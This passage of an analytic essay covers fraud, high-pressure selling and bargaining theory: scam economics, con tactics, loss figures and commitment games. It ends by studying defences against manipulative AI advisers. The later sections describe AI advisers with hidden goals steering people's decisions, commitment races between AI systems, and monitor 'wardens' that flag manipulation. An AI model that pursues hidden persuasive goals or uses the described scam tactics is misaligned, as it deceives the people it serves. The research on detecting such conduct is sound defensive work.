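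Familiarity did not make up for these weak arguments, but Velez and colleagues did not test whether knowing the user helped. In every group, the assistant could draw on the user's preferences, and only its instructions about basic income differed. A direct test would have one model argue for the same conclusion with access to months of the person's own conversations, a stranger's conversations, or none. Comparing the first two conditions would show whether accurate knowledge of the person adds anything beyond a personal tone.

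None of these trials did this, although *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Claude already store memories about users and use them in their answers. Months of records could show which friends a person trusts, which arguments have worked before and when the person tends to give in. The records might be more useful for choosing the moment, or whom to approach, as fraudsters do, than for improving the argument.

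## What do fraud and high-pressure selling show?

Fraudsters profit from other people's wrong predictions. A victim hands over money expecting a prize or an investment return that the fraudster knows won't come. This private information is part of his advantage, but he also needs someone to believe him. He can work out what would convince a particular person, or contact so many people that he finds one who needs little convincing.

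### Letting victims select themselves

Sending an email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes time, and many of them will back out before they pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a problem of sorting people. A person is viable if pursuing them ends in a payment. Let G be the fraudster's net gain from a viable person, C the cost of pursuing anyone else and d the share of people who are viable. Pursuing everyone pays only if

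d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are viable, for example, a victim must be worth more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt.

When few people would fall for a fraud, even an accurate test for finding them mostly flags people who wouldn't. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is viable, meaning they will pay, and a fraudster has a test that flags 99% of viable people and 1% of everyone else. In a population of a million, it flags 99 of the 100 viable people and 9,999 of the other 999,900. So 0.98% of the 10,098 people flagged will pay, and the fraudster wastes 101 conversations for each victim.

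A fraudster can do better with an absurd message. Suppose a victim is worth 50 times the cost of a wasted conversation. With the test above, the fraudster loses the equivalent of 5,049 conversations per million people. If he instead tells a story so implausible that it puts off half of the viable people and all but ten of the others, he finds 50 victims, wastes ten conversations and gains the equivalent of 2,490. A more believable story would attract more replies, including more from viable people, but would earn less. Herley thinks this is why so many scam emails mention Nigeria, a country that many people associate with scams. On a website that catalogues such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country.

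The fraudster in this model needs to know very little about anyone, because victims identify themselves by replying. When victims are rare, he would also find it hard to get better at choosing targets, because he would have few examples to learn from.

Herley's explanation comes from his model, not from evidence about how fraudsters choose their words. Fraudsters may mention Nigeria simply because they copy each other. *The psychology of scams* (2009), a study by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, then a British consumer regulator, notes that scammers often copy earlier scams. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* objects that scams succeed by exploiting particular biases, which can leave victims confident despite warnings from friends and banks. Herley's account and this one could both be right, since the first message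 affects who replies and later messages affect who pays.

A fraudster can select victims much more easily with a list of people who have paid before. Suppose 1 in 10 people on such a list is viable. Out of 1,000 people, the same test flags 99 of the 100 viable ones and only nine of the 900 others, so 92% of the people it flags are viable. According to the Office of Fair Trading, fraudsters keep such "suckers lists". Some pose as lawyers or officials who can recover money the victim has already lost. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion.

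### Reactions that most people share

Fraudsters also rely on reactions that serve people well in ordinary life. In *Understanding scam victims*, Stajano and Wilson (2009) drew seven principles from scams that Wilson and his colleagues tried on members of the public for the BBC television series *The Real Hustle*. They published a shorter journal version in 2011. The table paraphrases the principles from their 2015 summary.

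| Principle | What the fraudster relies on |
|---|---|
| Distraction | People who are concentrating on what they want notice little else |
| Social compliance | Society teaches people not to question authority |
| Herd | People relax when others seem to be taking the same risk |
| Dishonesty | People who have joined in something illegal can't easily ask for help |
| Kindness | Most people like to help |
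| Need and greed | Anyone who knows what people want can steer them |
| Time | People in a hurry reason less |

Pretending to have authority can be very effective. In one episode, Wilson posed as a police officer, told a man to stay in his chair or face arrest, and drove away. The man sat there for more than 20 minutes. Some of the costliest impersonation scams reported to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) combine authority with urgency. They start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and persuade people that they need to move their money to protect it.

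Three-card Monte, a street betting game, shows how a fraudster can use a victim's own reasoning against him. The victim bets on which of three face-down cards is the queen, and most of the other players secretly work with the dealer. One of them bends a corner of the queen while the dealer seems to look away. The victim thinks he can't lose and bets heavily, but a skilled dealer can move the bend to another card while mixing the cards. Like the receiver in Alon and colleagues' simulation, the victim draws a sensible conclusion from evidence someone else arranged for him. Knowing the sleight of hand doesn't help, because if he picks the queen, an accomplice places a bigger bet and the dealer takes that one instead.

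The programme shows how these tricks work but not how often they work. When Wilson's team set up a fake recruitment agency, one applicant refused to give any personal details that a fraudster could use, and the producer cut her from the episode.

The Exeter psychologists interviewed victims, analysed real scam letters and emails, gave questionnaires to the public and posted a simulated prize draw. The most consistent features of the scams were appeals to authority and offers that stirred strong desires or fears. Fraudsters also asked for small first steps, which made victims feel committed to continuing. The FTC's (2025) case against the company Restoro fits this pattern. According to the complaint, pop-up warnings urged people to run a free scan, which reported problems whatever the computer's condition. The company then sold them software to fix the problems and told them to call to activate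 it, and the person who answered tried to sell them more. Restoro had to pay $26 million.

Legal selling uses many of the same methods. Stajano and Wilson point out that their principles closely resemble those the psychologist Robert Cialdini identified by observing salesmen. Cialdini's list includes reciprocity, the urge to return a favour, which is why a free gift can help sell something expensive. All these methods depend on knowing how people in general react, so a salesman can use them on someone he has just met.

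Longer frauds give the fraudster time to learn about the victim. A street hustle may take days or weeks, with new "proof" at each meeting. ASIS International describes investment frauds as often being long-term cons, and they accounted for about half of the losses Americans reported in 2025, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Much of the money may therefore go to fraudsters who know their victims fairly well. But investment fraudsters also ask for larger sums, and loss figures don't measure how much their knowledge of the victim contributed.

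### Who falls for it

Different people fall for different frauds. In 2024, Americans aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money to a technical-support scam. A trade-press survey described in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* found that younger, affluent and college-educated people were the most exposed to scams, though exposure doesn't always lead to loss. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform puts the total losses older people reported to the FBI in 2025 at $7.7 billion, 59% more than the year before.

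Knowing about a subject doesn't reliably protect people from frauds involving it. The Office of Fair Trading found that victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam. People who played legitimate lotteries were more likely to fall for fake ones, and some knowledge of investments could also increase the risk. This may be partly because people interested in investments look at more offers. Victims also reported thinking harder about the offer than non-victims did, but many non-victims had thrown it away almost unread.

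Some victims had successful careers, and some suspected a fraud but treated it as a long-odds bet. Many avoided telling their families, as if they feared being told it was a mistake. Modic and Lea's *Scam Compliance and the Psychology of Persuasion* links falling for scams to self-control, the need for consistency, and responses to authority and social influence.

The Office of Fair Trading estimated that 10% to 20% of the population is particularly vulnerable to scams, whereas Herley suggests that perhaps 1 person in 10,000, or fewer, would fall for a Nigerian email. Both could be true, because someone who would never answer that email may still fall for a different scam. Herley gives the extreme example of 10,000 kinds of fraud that each work on a different 1 person in 10,000. Everyone would fall for one of them, yet fewer than 1% of people would become victims, because fraudsters couldn't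 profitably find the right people for each. A fraudster who could tell which scam would work on which person wouldn't have this problem, so detailed knowledge of individuals might help more in fraud than it did in the political persuasion experiments.

### Why victims keep quiet

A fraudster who has taken someone's money still has to worry about what the victim will do next. *On Cooling the Mark Out* (Goffman, 1952) describes how con men dealt with this problem. They let the victim, or "mark", win a little money in a rigged gamble, persuaded him to bet more, and then staged an accident in which he lost everything. Most of the con men then left, but one might stay to console the mark and keep him from going to the police.

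The mark needed consoling for the lost money and for the damage to his self-image. By joining in, he had come to see himself as a shrewd man about to make a quick profit, and now he had to accept that he was an easy victim. The con man's job was to offer him a less humiliating way to see what had happened. He might let the mark vent his anger, or stall him with hope that the money was not lost. Often the mark kept quiet to save face, which suited both of them. Goffman supports his account with examples rather than measurements, but the British interviews also found that victims blamed themselves and lost self-esteem.

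Such shame may help explain why so few victims report fraud. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. Official totals therefore leave out most losses, and estimates of the true figure vary greatly.

| Losses covered | Year | Reported | Estimated true loss |
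|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer fraud (FTC) | 2024 | over $12 billion | up to $195.9 billion |
| US consumer fraud (FTC) | 2025 | $15.9 billion | not given |
| US fraud against people aged 60 and over (FTC) | 2024 | about $2.4 billion | $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion |
| US internet crime (FBI) | 2025 | nearly $21 billion | $148.2 billion |
| UK mass-marketed scams (Office of Fair Trading) | 2006 | not given | £3.5 billion |

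The figures for older people come from Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*, and the FBI's total comes from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The $148.2 billion is the Consumer Federation of America's estimate, reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The American totals overlap because the FBI passes reports to the FTC's database. The British estimate is two decades old, so it is weak evidence of losses today.

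Estimates of total fraud losses depend on who reports. If only 4.8% of victims complained, and they lost as much on average as those who didn't, the $12 billion reported in 2024 would imply about $250 billion in total. But people with larger losses are probably more likely to complain, which would make the total smaller.

### Time to reconsider

Many countries give people time to back out of a pressured sale. In the United States, someone who spends $25 or more with a door-to-door seller can usually cancel within three business days. In the European Union and the UK, buyers usually have 14 days to cancel purchases made on the doorstep, by phone or online.

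A cooling-off period helps people who regret a purchase once the salesperson has gone, but it does less for those who still believe something false. The FTC alleged that dealers for Aqua Finance went door to door misleading people about the terms of loans for water-treatment equipment. Some buyers ended up with thousands of dollars of unexpected debt, and the company's legal claims on the equipment made it harder for some to sell or refinance their homes. People might discover a problem like that only years later. A settlement provided $20 million in refunds and cancelled $23.6 million of debt.

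The right to cancel also doesn't help against a fraudster who has disappeared, so any delay has to come before he collects the money. In the survey reported by PYMNTS, nearly two-thirds of victims sent money within 24 hours. A pause before large transfers would give victims a chance to ask someone else, though many of the British victims had avoided doing so. Acting quickly after a transfer can also work. In 2024, an FBI team asked banks to freeze payments in 2,651 cases and stopped $469 million of the $651.5 million reported lost.

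### Fraud with the help of AI

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to count AI-related fraud separately. It recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Fraudsters used AI to produce fake social media profiles, identity documents and copies of people's voices.

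These figures probably miss many cases, because victims can't always tell that a fraudster used AI. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true loss at $6.3 billion, about seven times the reported amount. The multiple is about the same for internet crime as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether people report AI-related fraud more or less often than other kinds. We also can't tell from the complaints how much the fraudsters would have stolen without AI.

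Herley's model suggests that cheaper conversations could matter even if AI gives fraudsters no better understanding of their victims. Suppose a fraudster makes $2,000 from each victim, and a failed conversation costs $20 of someone's time. Pursuing everyone who replies pays only if more than 1 in 101 of them is viable. If an AI system cuts the cost to 20 cents, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,001. The fraudster then has much less reason to put people off with an absurd story, so more people would receive believable ones. He could also afford enough conversations to learn what viable people have in common.

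Lower costs would also weaken the defence offered by scambaiters, who pretend to fall for scams to waste the fraudster's time. In one of Herley's examples, reducing the share of viable people from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million cuts the number of victims 3,500-fold, so enough decoys could do a fraudster a lot of damage. They would do little if each conversation cost the fraudster almost nothing.

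### Fraudsters can walk away

Herley's fraudster makes his money by ignoring nearly everyone, and he can drop anyone who becomes suspicious. His success with the few who remain is weak evidence of how he would do against a particular wary person. Goffman noticed that a con man can leave town after cheating someone, while a business such as a restaurant has to stay and deal with a disappointed customer's complaint. An AI system that works under a fixed group of overseers, the people who check and correct its work, also can't leave to look for more trusting ones.

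Because fraudsters are human, they can use their own reactions to predict their victims', but they can pursue only a limited number of people at once. An AI system can hold far more conversations, but has to learn from data how people react. The simplest defence against fraud is to throw the message away unread, which an AI system's overseers can't do because their job is to read what it produces.

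## Can ignorance or self-binding protect the weaker bargainer?

Someone who throws away a fraudster's message unread can't fall for it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that in honest bargaining, too, a party that can't hear a threat, can't concede or has given up its authority to decide may do better than a flexible one.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. A seller who knows this can hold out for nearly that much. Suppose the buyer first makes a legally binding bet with a third person, under which she forfeits $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost her more than $21,000, so she will refuse it. A seller who has seen the bet can still predict her perfectly, but this no longer helps him get more than $16,000. He does best to sell at that price, provided he prefers it to keeping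 the house.

The bet is a commitment, a visible and hard-to-reverse restriction on one's own later choices. The buyer could also send an agent who is authorised to spend only $16,000 and can't get more in time. The limit has to be well below the most she would pay. In simulations by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, sellers who learned a buyer's budget raised their offers towards it.

Schelling (1980, first published 1960) extended the argument to communication in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A mandatory secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, which stops them from selling their votes but also makes threatening them pointless. A business that has a collection agency pursue its debtors no longer hears their pleas. But someone who doesn't know that his threat can't be heard may make it anyway and then feel obliged to carry it out, which hurts both sides. Schelling therefore thought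 that soldiers facing a riot should make it obvious that no messages are getting through.

### Dividing ten units

Strategic ignorance means deliberately and visibly not learning something, so that others cannot use one's knowledge of it. Suppose two people have 10 units to divide. The first mover demands a whole number of units, and then the responder does the same. If the demands total 10 or less, each person gets what they demanded, and otherwise neither gets anything.

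A responder who sees a demand of 9 should ask for 1, because asking for more would leave him with nothing. The first mover foresees this and demands 9, so seeing her demand weakens the responder's position.

Now suppose he turns his back before she makes her demand, and she sees him do it. Her demand can no longer influence his, so they are in effect moving at the same time. If each expects the other to ask for 5, asking for 6 earns nothing and asking for 4 earns only 4, so 5–5 is stable. Every other pair of demands that adds up to 10 is stable too, including 9–1. Turning away removes the first mover's advantage, but the players will split equally only if both expect an equal split.

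Secret ignorance would not help the responder. If the first mover can't tell whether he looked, her demand will be the same either way, and by not looking he gives up the chance to fit his own demand to it.

### What people did in the laboratory

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested this game with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen, who played 15 rounds with changing partners and 100 points to divide. In one version, the responder decided whether to see the first mover's demand, and the first mover learned of this decision before making the demand. Fewer than 40% of responders chose ignorance in the first round, but more than 85% did by the end, and the average across rounds was 70.7%. In another version, the first mover didn't learn what the responder had decided, and only 18.2% of responders chose ignorance. The table gives the average points per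 round.

| First mover knew the responder's decision | Responder's decision | First mover earned | Responder earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not to look | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Yes | To look | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| No | Not to look | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| No | To look | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Responders who visibly chose not to look at the first mover's demand earned about 15 points more than those who looked. When responders made that choice, about nine in ten players on each side asked for exactly 50. Responders decided for themselves whether to look, so those who looked may have differed in other ways, but responders who had no choice and always saw the demand also earned only 34.6 points. First movers earned no less when the responder chose not to look, because fewer rounds ended with nobody being paid.

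The gain was much smaller than the theory predicts. In theory, an informed responder should get at most 1 point out of 100, yet these responders got more than 30, because they often refused to give way. Among those who always saw the demand, 22% asked for too much when the first mover had demanded 65, which left both with nothing. This rose to 32% for a demand of 70, 35% for 75 and 70% for 80. On average, those four demands earned the first mover about 51, 48, 49 and 24 points, which is hardly more than an equal split at best and much less at worst. People's willingness to lose money over an unfair demand already protected them to some extent, without any formal commitment.

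Responders also needed many rounds to learn that looking hurt them, whereas most people saw at once when looking was useful. Someone who buys a house once or twice in a lifetime won't get that practice.

### Choosing not to know

Ignorance chosen on purpose may provoke resentment. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) studied this with 592 people, but the ignorant party was the one making the offer. A proposer chose between options A and B, and the responder could accept the choice or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Option A always paid the proposer €6. Chance determined whether A was also the better option for the responder or left the responder with only €1, and the responder always knew which.

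When option A was bad for responders, 15 of 16 accepted it if the experimenters had kept the proposer ignorant, compared with 11 of 16 if the proposer knew. In other versions, proposers could choose whether to find out. About 24% chose ignorance when the responder would learn of their choice, and 12% when the choice stayed hidden.

Deliberate ignorance worked less well than imposed ignorance. Seven of 12 responders (58%) accepted the bad option from a proposer who had chosen not to know, compared with 14 of 35 (40%) when the proposer had looked. This difference could easily be chance. In another version, attempts to look failed half the time, so an ignorant proposer might have tried to find out. Acceptance was then 68% for ignorant proposers and 40% for informed ones, which is stronger but still inconclusive evidence that ignorance raises acceptance.

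When option A was bad for the responder, proposers who offered it in deliberate ignorance were accepted 58% of the time and earned €3.50 on average. Those who chose to find out and offered it anyway earned €2.40. But option B paid the proposer only slightly less than €6, and responders always accepted it when proposers knew the facts from the start. Choosing ignorance therefore raised earnings only for proposers determined to make the selfish offer.

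Conrads and Irlenbusch also describe an experiment by Poulsen and Tan (2007), in which responders stated in advance the smallest offer they would accept. When the proposer could look at this figure before making an offer, responders had a reason to raise it, and they set higher minimums. About a third of proposers declined to look and offered half.

### When one side can simulate the other

An AI system's code may let someone else predict its choices just as exactly as the responder sees the first mover's demand. In the trust game of Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can pay to check whether Bobble's AI assistant would steal her savings. If checking costs c thousand dollars, Bobble cheats with probability c/100 in the better equilibrium, and Alice's average gain in thousands of dollars is

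25 × (1 − c/100) − 100 × (c/100) = 25 − 1.25c.

Cutting the cost of a check from $7,000 to $700 lowers the rate of cheating from 7% to 0.7% and raises Alice's gain from $16,250 to about $24,100. She still checks five times in six, because that rate makes cheating and honesty equally profitable for Bobble, and the cost of a check doesn't affect Bobble's profits. If a check costs more than $20,000, she would lose money on average by accepting the deal, so she turns it down.

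If somebody pays Alice more than it costs her to check, she always checks. The simulated player then in effect moves first, because the simulator will see its decision and respond. This benefits both players in the trust game, where Bobble's most profitable commitment is to be honest. In the ten-unit game it benefits only the simulated player. Even if both players make their demands at the same moment, a player who knows that the other can foresee its demand will ask for 9, and the other will take 1. Similarly, when two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves, a driver who can foresee that the other will keep going has to swerve.

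A weaker party may therefore benefit from being easy to predict. If it can hold firm on a demand, the better modeller will see that and give way. But this result depends on the better modeller always playing its best response. One that has already committed to refusing such demands would not give way.

Commitment offers no such protection in zero-sum games. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first 1, and otherwise the first pays the second 1. If both pick at random, the first player loses an average of 0.8 per round (9/10 − 1/10). With free, perfect foresight, she wins 1 every round. Committing to a number wouldn't help the second player, since she would match it. Schelling likewise notes that ignorance can help a player only when the two sides' interests partly coincide.

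Foresight can also hurt both sides. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, two people can start a business that is worth 100 to each. One then locks her profit behind a four-letter password. If her partner guesses it, he gets 200 and she gets −10, but a wrong guess sends him to jail, a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, he won't try. If he could easily simulate her choice, however, he would steal the money. She would expect this and refuse to start the business, so neither would get the 100.

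Here the better modeller would gain from visibly giving up his ability. Schelling describes governments that do something similar. To get honest income figures, they look for ways to guarantee that the statistics office won't pass the figures to the tax office.

### A robot that cheats at random

A simulation may reveal how often an agent will cheat without revealing what it will do next. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* shows how this can make checking useless. In its version of the trust game, an honest deal earns Alice and Bob $20,000 each, while theft costs her $100,000 and checking costs $2,000. Bob can use a robot that is honest about five times in six. On average, Alice then just breaks even by trusting it:

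(5/6) × $20,000 − (1/6) × $100,000 = $0.

If she has already paid for a check, she has no reason to walk away from a robot that is slightly more honest than this, but she won't recover the $2,000. She can foresee that loss, so she doesn't check. Without checks, Bob does best to cheat, so she turns him down.

An intermediate option can solve the problem. Suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially, which earns each side $10,000 if it is honest and limits her loss to $25,000 if it isn't. She now prefers full trust only if the robot is honest at least 75/85, or about 88%, of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to make the robot that honest. He still sometimes uses a robot that always cheats, but if checking is cheap enough, both sides gain on average. The safer option protects Alice without her needing to predict the robot's next move.

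### The race to commit first

In Schelling's house sale, the seller could have made a binding promise of his own before the buyer placed her bet. If each side knows the other's limit, the first to make an irrevocable offer wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale.

The ten-unit game shows how much this can cost. Suppose each player can bind itself to demand 9 before finding out whether the other has done the same. If neither does, they split 5–5. If one does, the other takes 1, and if both do, neither gets anything. When the other player binds itself with probability q, the average payoffs are

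binding: 9(1 − q)
staying flexible: q + 5(1 − q).

Binding yields more as long as q is below 0.8. In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each therefore binds itself 80% of the time. Both bind themselves in 64% of games, and each averages only 1.8 units. There are also two equilibria in which one player always binds itself and the other never does, but the rules don't determine which player gets the 9.

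Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could race to commit first. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its next choice will give in to a credible threat, so others gain by committing before it does. This pressure may lead agents to commit before they have thought carefully. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they disagree about what is fair.

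Two well-known standards of fairness can give different answers. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, but B can't use more than 5. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives 5 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 10 for A and 5 for B, so A gets about 6.7 and B about 3.3. If each side has bound itself to the standard that favours it, A demands 6.7 and B demands 5. Together they demand more than the 10 units available, so they can't agree, although both are trying to be fair.

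Kokotajlo is not certain that this will be a serious problem. People often refuse to give in to bullies because giving in invites more bullying, and the responders in Copenhagen turned down many unequal demands. But he argues that AI systems may care less about their reputations and could make much firmer commitments by changing their own code.

A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence), at first proposed a form of strategic ignorance in which an agent avoids simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment, so that the other side's commitments can't influence it. The author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and the post now claims only that its solution could keep a small conflict between commitments from growing into a disaster.

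### Who gains more from a commitment

A better modeller can gain more from a commitment because it knows how much it can demand. In the earlier example of a take-it-or-leave-it price, knowing the buyer's value doubled the seller's average earnings. A party that guesses wrong may commit itself to terms the other side won't accept. If the owner of the $20,000 house would rather keep it than sell for less than $17,000, the buyer's bet rules out a sale that both would have wanted.

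The weaker party has some advantages. Schelling points out that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is. In a race to commit first, a party known to be unreachable is also better placed, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter it from making its own.

The other side may still get round the commitment. The house seller could offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from her bet. If he refuses, the seller can threaten to sell for $16,000, which would leave him with nothing. The buyer can make this harder by betting with many people. An AI company might share its source code to prove a commitment, but Kovařík and colleagues note that the code may be fake or the company may change it afterwards. The weaker party therefore needs good evidence to make its own commitments credible, and a way to check the other side's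 before relying on them.

### What ignorance costs

The responders in Copenhagen gave up very little by not looking, because the demand was the only thing they could have learned. In most negotiations, messages that contain demands also contain facts a party needs. In Schelling's words, a player who needs the other's cooperation "cannot turn off his hearing aid". A car buyer who ignores everything the dealer says may avoid the dealer's pressure but also miss a warning about the gearbox.

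Some kinds of ignorance make a bargainer easier to exploit. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite Roth and Murnighan (1982), who found that negotiators made lower offers when they knew the other person was unaware of how much money there was to divide. Someone who doesn't know the total can't tell whether an offer is fair. Not knowing the other side's demand is different, because it prevents the other side from using that demand as pressure.

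A mediator can sometimes pass on the useful information and withhold the rest. Schelling describes one who compares the two sides' offers and announces only whether they are compatible, so neither side learns what the other was willing to accept. This works only if both sides trust the mediator to keep the offers secret.

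## Can the weaker party protect itself by randomising, detecting or getting help?

A bargainer can gain from a commitment only if it has some idea of how much to demand. The weaker party can use other defences even if it knows almost nothing about its opponent. It can make its own moves unpredictable, watch for behaviour that doesn't fit any opponent it knows, or have someone else watch for trouble.

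### Randomising

In matching pennies, tossing a fair coin each round guarantees an average result of zero, however well the opponent understands the player. The guarantee holds only if the choices are truly random. Each fair toss provides one bit of randomness, so n rounds need n bits. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that if a player has only n(1 − ε) bits, an opponent who knows the player's strategy can win an average of at least ε per round.

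Suppose Odd tosses a coin to choose his first 50 plays, then repeats them in the same order for the next 50 rounds. He has used 50 random bits over 100 rounds, so ε is one half. An opponent who knows his method breaks even in the first 50 rounds and wins all of the last 50, an average gain of 0.5 per round. The loss can be much larger than ε. A player who shows heads 60% of the time, independently in each round, has 0.97 bits of entropy per round, so ε is about 0.03, but he loses 0.2 per round to an opponent who always bets on heads.

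*The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review of research on that game, notes that people perform poorly on randomisation tasks and are easily swayed, for example by an urge to copy their opponent. A very simple program can look for the resulting patterns. The physics experiment in *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) relied on unpredictable human choices, and it included a program that played matching pennies against people typing zeros and ones. The program used at most a player's last three choices to predict the next, picking whichever would complete the sequence the player had typed most often. After 0, 1, 1, for example, it would predict 0 if the player had typed 0110 more often than 0111. The paper also cites evidence that people's choices show fewer biases in competitive games that reward randomness, but tossing a coin is more reliable and takes little effort.

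A player who chooses by coin toss can't exploit an opponent's mistakes, and minimax play gives up more when the two sides' interests partly coincide. In Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, the minimax strategy is to invest nothing and keep all 20 units. But if the investor puts in all 20, the experimenter triples them to 60, and a partner who returns half leaves both sides with 30. Randomising can also do harm in such games. For example, two friends who each toss a coin to choose between two cafés will miss each other half the time.

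### Noticing that something is wrong

In Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game, the receiver mistook a deceptive sender for a random one, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers. To tell the two apart, the receiver has to check whether the offers resemble most of the sequences that a random sender produces.

Alon and colleagues built a detector that does this. In each round, it makes two checks for every type of sender the receiver knows. The first check simulates many sequences of offers from that type and compresses them with gzip, a common program for shrinking files, which shrinks repetitive sequences more. The real sender fails the check if its offers shrink much more or much less than most of the simulated ones.

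The second check compares the receiver's total earnings, R, with what it would have earned from simulated senders of that type. The real sender passes if

q(ω) ≤ R ≤ q(1 − ω),

where q(ω) is the amount that a share ω of the simulated totals fall below. A random sender's 12 offers add up to 6 units on average. If the receiver accepts them all and ω is 0.1, the total must be at least about 4.6. A sender that opens with 0.5 and then offers 0.1 eleven times hands over only 1.6.

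If a sender fails either check for a type, the receiver rules out that type for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every type, it rejects all further offers, even though rejecting them earns it nothing. The receiver still doesn't understand what the sender is doing, but a sender that can predict the receiver will foresee the refusal, so the detector works as a commitment to refuse.

The deceptive senders in these simulations knew exactly how the detector worked. They still posed as random senders, but had to vary their offers and hand over enough money to pass the second check. In one example, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. When only unprofitable offers would have passed, the sender made an offer that set off the detector.

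In zero-sum games, the detector switches to minimax play instead of refusing to deal. Alon and colleagues tested this in a game where chance selects one of two payoff tables and only the row player knows which. The first table gives what the row player wins from the column player:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

In the second table, Left always gives the row player 0, Middle always gives 4, and Right gives −2 for Top and 2 for Bottom. When the first table applies, a level-2 row player bluffs by opening with Bottom, the natural choice in the second. A level-1 column player then picks Left, expecting to lose nothing, and loses 4. But a level-3 column player recognises the bluff and picks Right, which wins it 2 per round. The row player can't represent such an opponent, but its detector picks up that the column player isn't behaving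 like a level-1 player. The row player then switches to Top, where its worst result is 0, and the column player can do no better than Middle.

The detector also penalises honest partners who are merely erratic. The receiver checks every round, and if the detector accepts only the middle 80% of simulated earnings, about one in five truly random senders will fail any given check.

Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for the two checks. Strict settings reduced the receiver's earnings when the sender was truly random. The deceptive sender that wanted to keep at least half of the money would deal only under loose settings. With the less demanding deceiver, some settings left the receiver's earnings roughly unchanged, while others cut them by more than half. No combination was best against all three senders. The detector can therefore make the outcome more equal without increasing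 the receiver's earnings.

### A third party in the conversation

A person talking to a persuasive chatbot can't simulate every type of chatbot, but another AI model can read the conversation and give warnings. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people. Each participant decided which candidate to hire, which files to let a coding assistant see, which plan to pitch to a board and which fund to invest in. They discussed each decision with an AI adviser, Gemini 3 Flash, which had a hidden goal in two of the four conversations and gave honest help in the others.

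Some participants also had a "warden", the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. It saw the conversation but not the adviser's private reasoning, and it could send the participant private notes but not block anything. Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios. It fell by 19 points in the hiring scenario, which could be due to chance.

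The warden also made people more wary of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the investment task, for example, it sometimes treated an honest interest in the highest expected return as a sign of manipulation. Whether the warden improves decisions overall therefore depends on how common dishonest advisers are. If a share a of advisers have a hidden goal, the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes when

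35.0a > 8.6(1 − a),

or when a is more than about 20%. If a manipulated decision costs ten times as much as an overcautious one, the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the people being persuaded. The adviser succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. A warden no more capable than the model it protected cut this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the adviser cut it to 10.8%. Wardens may protect people less than this, because the simulated targets followed the warden's advice more closely than the human participants did.

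A weak warden may do well because it only has to recognise pressure, not win the argument. Some of the benefit may come from suspicion alone, since telling the target model to be sceptical worked about as well as some wardens, though several other wardens did better. The content of the warnings also mattered, as the adviser's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could only send a fixed alert.

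Warnings can work even better when they reveal what the persuader is doing. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw on-screen labels identifying the chatbot's manipulative tactics and possible hidden motives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without labels. But the labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which a real user wouldn't have. When the researchers tried labelling replies from the text alone, two people's labels agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs.

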